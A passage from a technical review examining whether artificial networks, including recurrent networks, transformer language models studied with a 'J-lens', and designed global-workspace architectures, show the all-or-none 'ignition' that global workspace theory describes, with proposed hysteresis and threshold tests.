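Here, u is the input, c is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the neuron changes, and a is the strength of its self-excitation, between 0 and 2. Without input, the fixed points satisfy h = tanh(a h). If a is 1 or less, zero is the only solution. If a is above 1, zero is unstable and there is a stable state on each side of it. With a = 1.5, the stable states are at about −0.86 and +0.86, and a steady input above about 0.21 removes the negative one. The network's inputs also control a and c, so the network can learn when a neuron should keep or drop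 a value.

The table shows the average squared error when networks had to recall the first number in a sequence. Guessing the average every time gives an error of 1. The GRU and LSTM are standard recurrent designs.

| Length of sequence | Bistable neurons | Bistable neurons that also adjust one another | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.014 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 | 0.99 |
| 300 | 0.0013 | 0.0007 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
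| 600 | 0.16 | 0.0005 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The GRU was the most accurate at 50 steps, so bistable neurons are not necessary for short memories. Their advantage appears when the sequence is long.

*Basins of Attraction to Multiple Fixed Points in Discrete-time Hysteresis Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks of binary neurons with built-in hysteresis, and measures the size of each basin by counting the starting patterns that converge to its fixed point. Designs like these show that bistability can be useful, but they are not evidence that ordinary training would produce it.

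### Reusing the same attractors

A workspace has to serve many tasks, so it matters whether a network learns new attractors for each one. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained networks on up to 15 tasks and found that the networks reused the same structures across tasks, such as a ring of attracting states for remembering a direction. Even much larger networks without noise reused structures, so a shortage of units does not explain the reuse. The *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* now uses the same set of tasks to evaluate models of neural dynamics.

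One of the tasks requires the network to remember the direction of a stimulus and later respond in that direction. The network receives the same input before the stimulus and during the memory period, so its fixed points are also the same, with one in the center and a ring of others around it. Before the stimulus the network stays near the center, and afterwards it moves to the part of the ring that represents the stimulus direction. The network can therefore be in different states under the same input, depending on what came before.

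Driscoll and colleagues also trained a network to respond either in the direction of the stimulus or in the opposite direction, depending on a rule input. They changed the rule input gradually from one task to the other and searched for fixed points at each step. While the stimulus was present, the network had two stable points with an unstable one between them at every intermediate rule input. Changing the rule input moved the unstable point, so the network went to one stable point for the first task and to the other for the second. Running the network while gradually changing the rule input, once in each direction, would test it for hysteresis.

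### Networks defined by an equilibrium

A deep equilibrium model uses a fixed point as its output. A solver looks for a state h that satisfies h = F(h, x) for the current input x, instead of sending a signal through a set number of layers. Some versions restrict the connections so that every input has exactly one fixed point, which rules out bistability for any given input.

One such restriction is to make F a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two states by at most some constant below 1. F can then have only one fixed point, because it would have to leave two fixed points in place while also bringing them closer together. The self-exciting unit satisfies this condition if its recurrent strength w is between 0 and 0.4. With one fixed point per input, bistability is impossible, and so is any hysteresis that remains when the input changes slowly.

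The unit can still respond sharply when it has a single stable state for every input, as it does with w = 0.39. Its maximum gain is then 100, and its rate climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 while the input rises by only 0.13. A deep equilibrium model could therefore admit contents in an almost all-or-none way even if its solution is guaranteed to be unique.

Without such a guarantee, a model can have several solutions for one input, but its behavior need not depend on its history. If the solver always starts from zero and involves no randomness, the same input always gives the same answer. Starting each search from the previous solution could produce hysteresis. The solver may also follow a different path from the network's step-by-step dynamics and end at a fixed point that is unstable under those dynamics, so the number of solutions may differ from the number of attractors. The same questions apply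 to language models that repeat a block of layers.

### How far a memory latch resembles ignition

The three-bit network is a latch, a device that a brief pulse switches from one lasting state to another. Like the attractor models of ignition, it has a threshold and its activity outlasts the pulse. However, it has no resting state, because a bit stores content at both −1 and +1. In ignition, by contrast, the workspace goes from not holding a content to holding it. The network also holds all three bits at once, without competition between them.

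The direction network of Driscoll and colleagues is closer to ignition. Its central state represents "no stimulus yet", and the ring holds one direction at a time. If the center and the ring both attract activity under the same input, a boundary must separate their basins. The network should then return to the center after a stimulus too weak to carry it across the boundary, and settle on the ring after a slightly stronger one. Varying the stimulus strength would test whether the network has this detection threshold, which it was not trained to have.

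The models also differ in the scale of their feedback. Ignition in Dehaene and Changeux's model depends on long-distance connections. In the simpler network of Vecoven and colleagues, neurons have no recurrent connections to one another, so each value persists in a single cell without having to spread. Wang's test of briefly silencing one neuron would distinguish the two cases.

A latch also keeps its content until another pulse arrives, whereas ignition in the 2005 workspace network ended by itself. Training could produce activity that ends by itself if the task required a network to clear its memory after a few hundred milliseconds.

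### Training on faint stimuli

The most direct test would be to train a recurrent network to detect stimuli near threshold, then look for hysteresis and for two clusters of activity across identical trials. No published study appears to have done this.

In *Fronto-parietal networks shape human conscious report through attention gain and reorienting* (2023), Liu, Bayle and colleagues recorded from 727 sites in the brains of 13 patients who tried to detect faint striped patches. They then modeled the task with recurrent networks and found groups of units that matched groups of recording sites. Such a match could occur whether the network has one stable state or two. *A two region recurrent neural network reproduces the cortical dynamics* (2025) describes a model in which a slow decision region determines whether and when a faint stimulus counts as detected.

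It is easy to design a network whose state jumps. In *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (2017), a network with chosen connections starts in a low state and jumps to a higher one when a noisy input exceeds a threshold. Training might not lead to the same solution, because a network could also add up its input and apply a steep but continuous readout.

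The training target could easily bias the result. A network trained to output either 0 for "no" or 1 for "yes" will tend to have two clusters of outputs whatever happens inside it. If it also has to hold its answer during a delay, the need for memory may create two attractors unrelated to detection. As *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) notes, a readout with two peaks does not by itself identify recurrent circuitry.

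A better experiment would train some networks to give a graded estimate of stimulus strength immediately and others to give it after a delay. Researchers could then examine the units' activity before the readout and search for fixed points with and without the stimulus. If two stable states appeared even in the networks that respond immediately, detection itself would be the likely reason, because their task requires neither memory nor a yes-or-no answer.

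## Transformer language models

The trained networks described so far all feed their activity back into themselves. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has no such connections while it computes a single word, so it cannot keep a content active through feedback as the simulated cortex does. Yet in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that a model built by their company, Anthropic, switches sharply between two readings of an ambiguous word about a third of the way through its layers. Whether this counts as ignition depends on what is treated as time in a transformer and on which kind of all-or-none behavior the switch shows.

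### One pass through the layers

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. It converts each token into a vector called its embedding and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each position in the text has a residual stream, a vector that starts as the embedding and that every layer reads and adds to. If h is this vector, one layer changes it roughly as follows:

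h_new = h + attention + MLP.

Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The MLP, a small feedforward network, transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks the next token, often partly at random, adds it to the text and begins another pass.

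Within a forward pass, information never moves from a later layer to an earlier one. Attention gives a layer access to earlier positions, but only to what the layers below it computed there. Information from the top layer can return to the bottom only through the chosen token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single token carries at most about 17 bits, whereas the residual stream consists of thousands of numbers.

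### Depth and text as stand-ins for time

A transformer therefore has what Gurnee and colleagues call two time dimensions. The first is depth, in which a fixed number of layers process the same position one after another. The second is the sequence of tokens, in which each new position can draw on everything before it. The five meanings of "all-or-none" apply differently to the two dimensions.

| Property | Across layers in one pass | Across successive tokens |
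|---|---|---|
| Steep response | Possible | Possible |
| Two clusters for identical inputs | No, because the same input gives the same activations | Possible, because random word choices can send identical prompts different ways |
| Persistence after the input ends | Only as far as the last layer | Possible, through stored activations and generated text |
| Hysteresis | No, because every pass starts from the embeddings | Possible, if the earlier text counts as the system's state |
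| Exclusion of competing contents | Possible | Possible |

Whether a transformer can meet the condition on hysteresis depends on what counts as its input. If the input is the whole text so far, each input gives only one set of next-word probabilities, so the transformer cannot be bistable. If the input is only the latest sentence, the earlier text can act as the system's memory, and the same sentence can have different effects.

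A stack of layers can reproduce a loop for a limited number of steps, as the unrolled copy of the self-exciting unit did. Gurnee and colleagues add that a feedforward network is more flexible than a recurrent one, which is the special case where all the layers share the same weights. This flexibility also makes the layers harder to interpret, because activity that sharpens from layer to layer may be approaching an attractor, or each layer may be doing something different.

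### Reading what a model is ready to say

To look for a workspace, Gurnee and colleagues needed a way to find contents that are available for report. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects what the model will later say. For layer ℓ, they computed

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

The derivative measures how much the final vector at position t′ changes in response to a small change in the vector at layer ℓ and position t. The average covers the current position, all later positions and 1,000 samples of text. Averaging removes effects specific to one context and leaves an activation's general tendency to make the model produce particular tokens. Multiplying J_ℓ by the unembedding gives a direction in the residual stream for each token in the vocabulary.

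The J-space at a layer consists of the activations that a small number of these directions, usually up to 25, can produce. It accounts for no more than 10 percent of the variance in the model's activations but strongly influences the model's reports. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When they replaced the part of the item's representation inside the J-space with that of another item, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers on 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they replaced the part outside the J-space.

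Most of the results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, measured at 25 evenly spaced depths. Layers are numbered from 0 to 100, so "layer 38" is 38 percent of the way through the model. Several measurements place the workspace between layers 38 and 92. The lens mostly returns noise before that range and mostly shows the next word after it. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers lack reportable content or hold it in a form the lens cannot read.

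### Two countries in one embedding

In the experiment closest to a test of ignition, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a word that was partly one country and partly another. They took the embeddings of two country names, A and B, and replaced the word's embedding with the mixture

(1 − α)e_B + αe_A.

The researchers used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a word that mixed the two countries. For each combination, they varied the mixing parameter α from 0 to 1 and recorded the residual stream at the mixed word in every sampled layer. At α = 0.3, for example, the mixture is 70 percent country B and 30 percent country A.

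Their main measure, which does not use the J-lens, is how far the mixture's activation lies along the line from the activation for pure B to the activation for pure A, calculated for each trial and layer. This projection share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. In the early layers, it rose smoothly and roughly in proportion to α. From about layer 38, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched sharply at a threshold value of α. The switch remained about equally sharp through the later layers.

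The J-lens showed a matching pattern. In the very early layers, neither country ranked high in the readout. A few layers later, a country appeared when the input was nearly pure but not when it was ambiguous. By layer 38, one of the two countries ranked high even for the most ambiguous mixtures.

An appendix measures the sharpness of the transition by its width, the change in α that takes the share from 10 to 90 percent. A layer that passed on the mixture unchanged would have a width of 0.8. The measured width started large and fell steeply between about layers 21 and 42. It was somewhat smaller for the part of the activation along the two countries' J-lens directions than for the part outside the J-space, and it reached its minimum at an earlier layer.

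Gurnee and colleagues then chose the most ambiguous α for each pair and examined the trials separately. In the early layers, most shares were near 0.5. By about halfway through the model, the shares in the J-space had split into two clusters near 0 and 1, while many trials still had intermediate shares outside the J-space. By the middle of the workspace range, the shares had split both inside and outside the J-space, though more cleanly inside it.

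### A choice between contents

These results establish a steep response and two clusters, but each trial used a different sentence. A sentence about travel might favor one country slightly more than a sentence about food does. If so, a steep response with a threshold that varies between sentences would be enough to produce the two clusters. Suppose the transition width is 0.1 and the thresholds for one pair of countries have a standard deviation of 0.15. With the mixture set at the average threshold, about 74 percent of sentences would have a share below 0.1 or above 0.9, even though each sentence has only one response to each mixture. The two clusters in human listeners could be explained the same way, but here the input is known to vary.

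A sharp response also does not require an attractor. If the transition narrowed from 0.8 to 0.1 between layers 21 and 42, the response would need to become only about 50 percent steeper at each of the five steps between sampled depths. A chain of moderate amplifiers could do this without any state that activity returns to after a disturbance.

Perception experiments vary the strength of a stimulus, such as a masked digit or a faint sound, from undetectable to obvious, and test whether it enters the workspace at all. This experiment also differs from them because changing α replaces one country with another, so there is always a country to recognize. The switch therefore resembles a forced choice, or the winner-takes-all competition in Wong and Wang's decision circuit, more than it resembles detection. The model also never receives mixed embeddings in ordinary text, and it may treat a mixture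 as the nearest familiar word. Gurnee and colleagues cite related work by Janiak and colleagues, who found that the middle layers of language models divide mixed inputs into stable regions with sharp boundaries, so such categorization could be a general property of these layers.

The switch also occurred outside the J-space, in the part that makes up more than 90 percent of the activation. This is consistent with workspace theory, in which ignition amplifies the circuits that first extracted the information. The J-space changed earlier, which would fit that account if the J-space drove the rest, but both parts could also have followed a common cause at different speeds. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues held selected J-lens coordinates at fixed values throughout the pass. Fixing the two countries' coordinates at their ambiguous values could separate these explanations by showing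 whether the rest of the activation still settles on one country.

### Amplification and broadcast

Ignition is supposed to be self-amplifying as well as sharp. Gurnee and colleagues tested amplification by feeding single directions into the next layer's MLP and measuring the size of the output. Outputs for J-lens and random directions were about equal before the workspace range, but within it the output for J-lens directions rose to roughly ten times that for random directions.

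This is evidence of strong influence, but the measurement covers only the size of the output, not its direction. An MLP that turned "France" into a large signal for "Paris" would score high without reinforcing "France". Measuring how much of the output lies along the original concept's direction in the next layer would be closer to a test of self-amplification.

The evidence for broadcast across positions is stronger. A small set of attention heads, the components that copy information between positions, amplified J-lens directions and preserved which word each stood for. In a test of introspection, Gurnee and colleagues inserted a concept into the model's activations and asked the model to name any inserted thought. Normally, it named the concept on 54 percent of trials, but this fell to 9 percent when they switched off the top 1 percent of these heads. Switching off equal numbers of other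 heads did not reduce the rate.

They also decomposed activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a method that looks for directions that are rarely active. In the second half of the workspace range, the features aligned with the J-space were active less often than average but more strongly. They call this consistent with all-or-nothing ignition. This evidence is weak because a code for specific concepts will leave most of them inactive most of the time, whether or not any of them has a threshold.

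### Limited capacity without a protected content

On average, about 25 J-lens directions were active at a time in the workspace layers, but many corresponded to aspects of the same idea. Gurnee and colleagues therefore gave the model lists of 80 words and counted a word as present if it ranked among the top 25 in any workspace layer.

When the model read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held about six of the words already read at any point, and only one or two within a single layer. The number did not grow as the list continued. When the words came from one category, such as animals, the J-space held nearly the whole list after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. Apparently the J-space held the category, and the category's members came with it.

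When the words changed category, the old category quickly disappeared from the readout. After eight animals, a single color word was enough to fill the readout with colors. In lists made of four blocks of 20 words, each category stayed in the readout throughout its block and disappeared within the first few words of the next block. New content cleared the old, since words within a block could stay in the readout long after the model had read them.

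This is a form of exclusion, but in the J-space new content displaces old content, whereas in the attentional blink the first stimulus blocks the second. A strong enough input can also displace the current state of an attractor network, as in Brunel and Wang's memory circuit, so the displacement does not rule attractors out. But a basin of attraction would predict that established content resists weaker competing content, and the list experiments do not show this.

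*Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* (Tait, Rode and Bensemann, 2026), a preprint, proposes six markers of a workspace and explicitly does not count selection by recency as evidence of coordinated selection. The unrelated lists are open to this objection, because the words that remain are mostly the latest ones. A category's persistence through its whole block is harder to explain by recency alone. None of the six markers is ignition, though one requires that competing inputs do not automatically overwrite the workspace.

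### The tests that Dehaene and Naccache proposed

Dehaene and Naccache, two of the main developers of workspace theory, reviewed these findings while Anthropic was still working on them. In the first draft of *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they wrote in a heading that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". They kept the heading in the final version but added some of the later results beneath it.

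They had asked for three tests. In the first, researchers present a stimulus at graded strengths, such as an image at different contrasts. Activity outside the J-space in early layers should rise steadily, while the J-space should switch on at a threshold. In the second, researchers present the stimulus exactly at threshold and check whether the runs fall into two clusters. In the third, they have the model hold two concepts at once, which should cause interference if the workspace is a bottleneck. In their view, content should either enter the workspace or not, though its intensity can vary once it has entered.

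Dehaene and Naccache describe the country experiment as a quick transition to an all-or-none representation of one possibility. That is accurate for the choice between two countries, but the graded-contrast test would also cover the step from no content to some content. Researchers could run it on text as well as images by mixing a country's embedding with a neutral one, such as the average embedding of many words. Adding random noise to the embedding would then provide true repeated trials at threshold.

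The dual-task results are mixed. Gurnee and colleagues had the model copy a fixed sentence while concentrating on two other things, and used the J-lens to check which was present at each copied token. When both were concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, the second appeared on 46 percent of the tokens where the first did, compared with 53 percent in a control that used separate prompts. The two concepts therefore hardly interfered with each other.

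By contrast, a concept and an arithmetic problem, 3² − 2, shared a token only 9 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent in the control. The concept might appear at one token and the computed answer at the next. When the model had only the arithmetic to do, the answer ranked among the top five tokens in the readout at some point in the sentence on 95 percent of trials. This fell to 72 percent when the model had both tasks.

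People also struggle to do two demanding tasks at once, and alternating between tokens looks somewhat like a queue for a single processor. But a strict bottleneck should also have affected the two concepts, at least at individual tokens. Dehaene and Naccache conclude that the system has limited capacity, but that it is unclear whether its limits resemble people's. Gurnee and colleagues are also cautious about whether the competition they observed matches the sharp entry that workspace theory describes, and they have not identified the mechanism that lets a content into the J-space.

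The commentary is one of three that Anthropic invited and published in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, which other researchers can inspect without Anthropic's help.

### Sharp changes from layer to layer

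Rahbar's *The Ignition Index* measures how sharply a content becomes readable across a network's layers, which is easy to confuse with how sharply the network responds to input. It uses a probe, a classifier that reads the content from the activations, and fits a curve to the probe's accuracy across layers. A steep curve means that the content becomes readable within a few layers.

Such a curve doesn't show whether the response has a threshold in the input. If layer 10 of a network computed how loud a sound is and represented it as a number proportional to loudness, a probe for loud sounds would fail at layer 9 and succeed at layer 10. The curve over layers would be as steep as possible, even though the response to loudness was graded. A control with shuffled labels can show that a probe has found real information, but not whether the response to the input has a threshold. The country experiment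 avoids this problem by varying the input at every layer.

Very steep curves over depth are also hard to tell apart, because accuracy can't be measured between layers. If accuracy follows a logistic curve with steepness k per layer, it takes 4.4/k layers to rise from 10 to 90 percent of its range, so any k above 4.4 describes a transition narrower than one layer. If the middle of the curve lies halfway between two layers, accuracy rises from 0.7 to 99.3 percent of its range between them when k = 10, and from almost exactly 0 to 100 percent when k = 100. The data would hardly distinguish the two, so a tenfold difference in k could reflect noise. The same curve also has a much higher k if the fit expresses depth as a fraction of the whole network instead of in layers.

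The same caution applies, less strongly, to layer 38. Gurnee and colleagues sampled depths about 4 percent apart, and they acknowledge that in some of their comparisons between layers, this spacing makes the workspace seem to begin more abruptly than it does.

### Attention as one step towards an attractor

Although a pass has no loop, attention uses the same formula as a network built out of attractors. A Hopfield network stores patterns as stable states and completes a partial or noisy pattern by moving towards the nearest one. In its modern, continuous form, each step replaces the current state ξ with a weighted average of the stored patterns x_i:

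ξ_new = Σ softmax(βx_i · ξ) x_i.

The softmax gives more weight to patterns that resemble ξ more closely, and β sets how much more. In a transformer, the query vector that attention uses to search earlier positions replaces ξ, and the information at those positions replaces the patterns.

With two stored patterns, +1 and −1, the formula reduces to ξ_new = tanh(βξ). For β = 2, this has attractors near −0.96 and 0.96. A state of 0.1 moves to 0.20 after one step, then to 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94, so it takes several steps to get close to an attractor. A transformer layer applies one such step, adds the result to the residual stream instead of replacing it, and is followed by another layer with different weights. Attention could therefore help sharpen an interpretation over depth, but only if successive layers happen to move the state in the same direction.

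Repeated attention has another effect, which is to pull the vectors at different positions together. A simplified model shows this most clearly. Suppose every layer applies the same attention, there are no MLPs, and all vectors keep a length of 1. For two positions whose vectors are separated by an angle θ,

dθ/dt = −2 sin θ / (1 + exp(β(1 − cos θ))).

The angle always shrinks, so the two vectors eventually become identical, but the speed depends strongly on β. At an angle of 90 degrees, they approach each other about 6,000 times more slowly with β = 10 than with β = 1. With β = 10, they would seem to stay in place over the few dozen layers of a real model.

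The separate groups are therefore metastable. The model also reverses the usual role of the attractor. Its only stable state is one in which all positions carry the same vector and can no longer be distinguished, so anything useful happens before the model reaches it. This clustering is also not ignition, because vectors can become more alike without any content crossing a threshold.

### Repeating the same layers

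Attractors become plausible when a model runs the same layers more than once. Dehaene and Naccache cite *Universal Transformers* (2019) and *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) for the idea that consecutive transformer layers can be equivalent to a recurrent network. If a few repeated blocks reproduce an image model's layers well, researchers can run those blocks beyond the original depth and see where the activity goes. Any attractor they find would be a property of the repeated blocks, and the original model, which stops at its last layer, may never get close to it.

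Looped language models, such as Huginn, repeat a block of layers by design, so their activity can settle or keep changing as the number of repetitions grows. They permit a more direct test of bistability than an ordinary transformer. Researchers can run the model twice on the same text, starting the loop from a different internal state each time and continuing until the state stops changing. In the two-pattern example, adding a constant input of 0.3 gives ξ_new = tanh(2ξ + 0.3). The loop ends near −0.91 if it starts at −1, and near 0.98 if it starts at 1. When the input exceeds about 0.53, every starting value leads to the high state.

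Researchers can search looped models for fixed points, as they do with other recurrent networks. A bistable loop should also take longest to settle when the input leaves it close to the boundary between basins. For example, with β = 2 and no outside input, a start at 0.01 needs about three more repetitions than a start at 0.1 to reach the same point. But a designer may want a looped model to give the same answer wherever it starts, and training it to do so would remove the history dependence that this test is meant to detect.

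### Persistence through text

Ordinary transformers can still keep a content available for thousands of tokens. Attention can retrieve an activation from any earlier position, so the model does not need the sustained activity of an ignited state. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to accounts of human working memory in which temporary changes in synapses store an item without continuous firing.

A language model can also store information in the text it generates. Removing the strongest J-space contents reduced the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the written steps hold information that the J-space would otherwise have to hold. Tait and colleagues similarly find at most partial evidence for a workspace in language models alone, and stronger evidence in models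 connected to tools and external memory.

Dehaene and Naccache proposed testing persistence with an analogue of trace conditioning, in which an animal has to link two stimuli separated by a gap. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic suggested using sequences whose first word determines the last, so that a sequence starting with "violin" always ends with "river", with a varying number of distracting words in between. In preliminary results, removing J-space contents impaired the prediction across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent. The J-space therefore seems to help bridge the gap, but it may not have held "violin" throughout. Attention could have retrieved the word when it was needed, with the J-space essential only for using it.

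Transformers most clearly lack activity of their own. The 2005 network ignited spontaneously, and the brain stays active at rest, but a transformer does nothing until it receives text. Dehaene and Naccache regard this lack of autonomous recurrence as a key difference, which depth and successive tokens only partly make up for. They note that a model left to continue from its own output produces a stream of words partly analogous to William James's stream of thought.

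The text a language model generates could in principle have attractors, with the recurrent loop running through the model's written answers. Suppose a model repeatedly answers a question with one of two countries, and let m be the average of its recent answers, counting each as +1 or −1. If the expected next answer is tanh(1.5m + b), where b is the evidence in the latest question, the equation is the same as for the bistable artificial neuron of Vecoven and colleagues. Without evidence either way, the average would stay near one of that neuron's two stable states for a long time.

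### A hysteresis test

The country mixtures could be adapted to look for such a loop. The model would read one long text in which α rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 from sentence to sentence, and another in which α falls from 1 to 0. The experiment would record the α at which the projection share in the workspace layers crosses 0.5. If the switch to country A in the rising text came at a higher α than the switch back in the falling text, the difference would need an explanation.

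Earlier sentences could produce a gap merely by priming the model to expect the same country again. Three variations would help to separate this from bistability:

- Each mixture also appears alone in a fresh text, which gives the threshold without any history.
- Each step lasts for one, five or 20 sentences, to check whether the gap shrinks towards zero as a mere lag would.
- In half of the texts, the model writes down the country after each sentence. In the other half, it only reads.

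The third variation matters most because of how attention works. Without written answers, an influence that passes from one position to another has to move up at least one layer each time, so in a model with 60 layers it can be passed on at most 60 times. Later positions can still attend to the original sentences for as long as those sentences remain in the text, but the model can't keep regenerating its own interpretation unless written answers carry the result of the last layer back to the first.

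If the gap persisted under slow changes only when the model wrote answers, researchers could replace the last few answers with the other country and continue the series. A state held in the text should then switch to match the edited answers, even with the evidence unchanged. The model should choose its most probable answer each time, because random choices could hide a real gap. If the answers follow the tanh equation above, the gap would extend from b = −0.21 to b = 0.21, however slowly the evidence changed.

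In a looped model, researchers could run the same test without keeping earlier text in the context. They would present each mixture alone, let the loop settle, and use its final state as the starting state for the next mixture. Any gap that remained after enough repetitions at each step would have to come from the model's internal state, because the model would have no access to earlier sentences or answers.

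## Artificial networks built with a global workspace

The J-space emerged without being designed as a language model learned to predict text. Other researchers build a workspace into a network from the start, so its equations show whether anything in it could ignite. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, whose language agents store their workspace as text, divide the workspace's function into uptake, which determines what enters, and broadcast, which sends that content to the other modules. Activity in a workspace can sustain itself only if the current content also helps produce the workspace's next state.

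### A shared space between specialist networks

In *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory*, VanRullen and Kanai (2020) proposed connecting networks already trained for separate tasks, such as recognizing images or producing speech. Each network has a latent space, a layer whose activity represents the main features of its inputs, so that similar images or words lie close together. The workspace is another latent space that learns to translate between the others.

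The system can learn to translate between specialists' spaces without matched examples. It translates a vector from one specialist's space to another's and back, and training reduces the difference between the result and the original. This objective is called cycle consistency. The shared space has at least roughly as many dimensions as a single specialist's space but far fewer than all the specialists' spaces combined, so inputs have to compete for room.

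Attention controls what enters the workspace. The workspace sends out a query based on the current task, and when a specialist's key matches it, the system connects that specialist and copies its vector into the workspace. A very strong or surprising input has a "master key" that matches the query for any task. The workspace then translates the vector into every other specialist's format, but only connected specialists receive their translations. A movement plan can therefore be in the workspace without causing the movement.

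The switch between connected and disconnected is the sharpest nonlinearity in this design. However, VanRullen and Kanai suggest that "ignition" might instead be the reverberation that follows, as each translation feeds back into the shared space and can change it.

Reverberation alone doesn't provide two stable states, and cycle consistency works against them because it requires the loop to translate both faint and strong contents accurately. Suppose each pass around the loop replaces a content with its back-translation. If the translation were perfect, every content would be a fixed point, and the workspace would hold a faint image just as well as a vivid one, with no threshold between them. If each pass instead weakened the content by 5 percent, only 36 percent of its strength would remain after 20 passes. Bistability requires a loop that weakens faint contents and strengthens strong ones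 up to a limit.

Contents also exclude one another less strongly than in the simulated cortex. Several specialists can be connected at once, and the limits come from attention and the size of the shared space rather than from inhibition between contents.

The design's main advantage is that one specialist can work on another's representations. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025) built on this by chaining operations through a workspace. Each intermediate result has to last until the next step, but an ordinary stored vector is enough.

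### Competition for a few slots

In *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) built and trained a workspace made of a few memory slots, each holding a vector. The modules can be positions in a transformer or parts of a recurrent network. At each step, the modules compete to write to the slots, and then all modules read from them. This replaces direct communication between every pair of modules.

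Each slot forms a query from its current content and compares it with a key from each module. In soft competition, a softmax converts the scores into weights, and every module writes in proportion to its weight. In top-k competition, only the k highest-scoring modules write, and they share the weight.

The table shows both methods for three modules, A, B and C, with k = 2. A scores 2.00 and B scores 1.01 throughout, while C's score rises from just below B's to just above it.

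| C's score | Soft weights of A, B and C | Top-2 weights of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.575, 0.214, 0.211 | 0.729, 0.271, 0 |
| 1.02 | 0.572, 0.213, 0.215 | 0.727, 0, 0.273 |

C's soft weight hardly changes, but its top-2 weight jumps from 0 to 0.273. The jump is abrupt but not all-or-none, because C still shares the slot with A.

Neither method stores its previous choice, so neither shows hysteresis. If C's score falls back to 1.00, B immediately regains its place. If the input disappears and all three scores fall to zero, the soft weights become equal and the top-2 rule must break a three-way tie.

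Sharper selection also made little difference to performance. One task tested whether a transformer could locate a target object, sometimes hidden under others, in the final frame of a video. Accuracy was 71.3 percent with soft competition and 71.1 percent with top-k competition, compared with 70.8 percent for a transformer without a workspace. The gap between the two kinds of competition is smaller than the variation Goyal and colleagues reported for soft competition alone.

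The number of slots mattered more when the network had to predict the motion of bouncing balls. Its average squared error was 0.135 with two slots, 0.035 with five and 0.080 with ten, compared with 0.083 without a workspace. A limited capacity can therefore be useful, but with too few slots the network made worse predictions than it did without a workspace.

A slot can keep its content for a while after the competition has moved on. For a single number m in a slot, the update is

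m_new = i tanh(a) + f m,

where a is what attention delivers, and i and f are gates between 0 and 1 that the network adjusts. If f stays at 0.9 and nothing new arrives, m loses about half its value in seven steps. Goyal and colleagues tested the importance of this memory by resetting the slots at every layer, and the network then learned to answer questions about pictures of shapes much more slowly. Carrying content forward is therefore useful, but their test doesn't show that the content has to be bistable, since a gradually fading trace also carries information forward.

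### Cutting a workspace's capacity

In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Yin Jun Phua measures ignition in an artificial agent. The agent moves around a small grid, sees two brief cues and has to report each one later. The cues can affect its actions only through a workspace of four slots, each holding 16 numbers.

Each new vector goes into the first empty slot of this workspace, or replaces the content of one particular slot if all are full, so vectors do not compete for entry. Phua therefore describes the experiment as a test of capacity and broadcast, not of competitive access.

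Phua defines ignition as a sudden, nonlinear jump in workspace activation. He measures it by calculating the overall size of the activation at each moment and finding the steepest rise. The table gives averages over 20 independently trained agents.

| Slots | Trials with both cues correct | Steepest rise in activation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.5% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 28.1% | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0% | 0 |

Performance clearly depends on the workspace, but it is less clear that ignition weakens between four slots and two, because the 95 percent intervals for the steepest rise overlap (0.06 to 0.26 and 0.02 to 0.10).

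A separate index of broadcast fell from 0.66 with four slots to 0.03 with two, but its formula makes this drop almost inevitable. The index measures how evenly each slot's similarity is spread over the other slots. An even spread gives 0.67 with four slots, but with two, each slot can be compared with only one other, so the result has to be close to zero. The index also doesn't measure how many other systems receive the slots' content, because it compares the slots only with one another.

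In a finer test with five capacity levels, Phua trained a decoder to identify a stimulus from the agent's internal activity when the agent couldn't report it. The decoder worked about equally well at every capacity from 25 to 100 percent and failed when the workspace was gone. Phua calls the collapse in markers of access analogous to ignition but says he has not found a precise threshold. However, removing a signal's only route would also abolish the signal in a network that responded smoothly to input.

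The ignition measure could not distinguish a steep response from a bistable one, and it could even give a higher score to a system that had neither a steep response nor bistability. A buffer that stores a vector of size 1 jumps by 1 in a single step. The bistable unit with w = 1, updated every 2 milliseconds and given a pulse of 0.3, never rises by more than about 0.05 in a step. The buffer would score about 20 times higher, although it has no self-amplification and would store a weak vector as readily as a strong one. A better experiment would keep all four slots, vary the strength of the cue and measure what remains after the cue ends.

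The agent's version of backward masking has a similar limitation. With four slots, the trace of a cue survived four masks, but with two slots it was gone by the second mask. The masks displaced the cue by filling the slots. A cue doesn't get stronger while it is stored, so the interval before the mask doesn't have the effect it has in attractor models, where feedback needs time to build up.

### Ignition as the opening of a route

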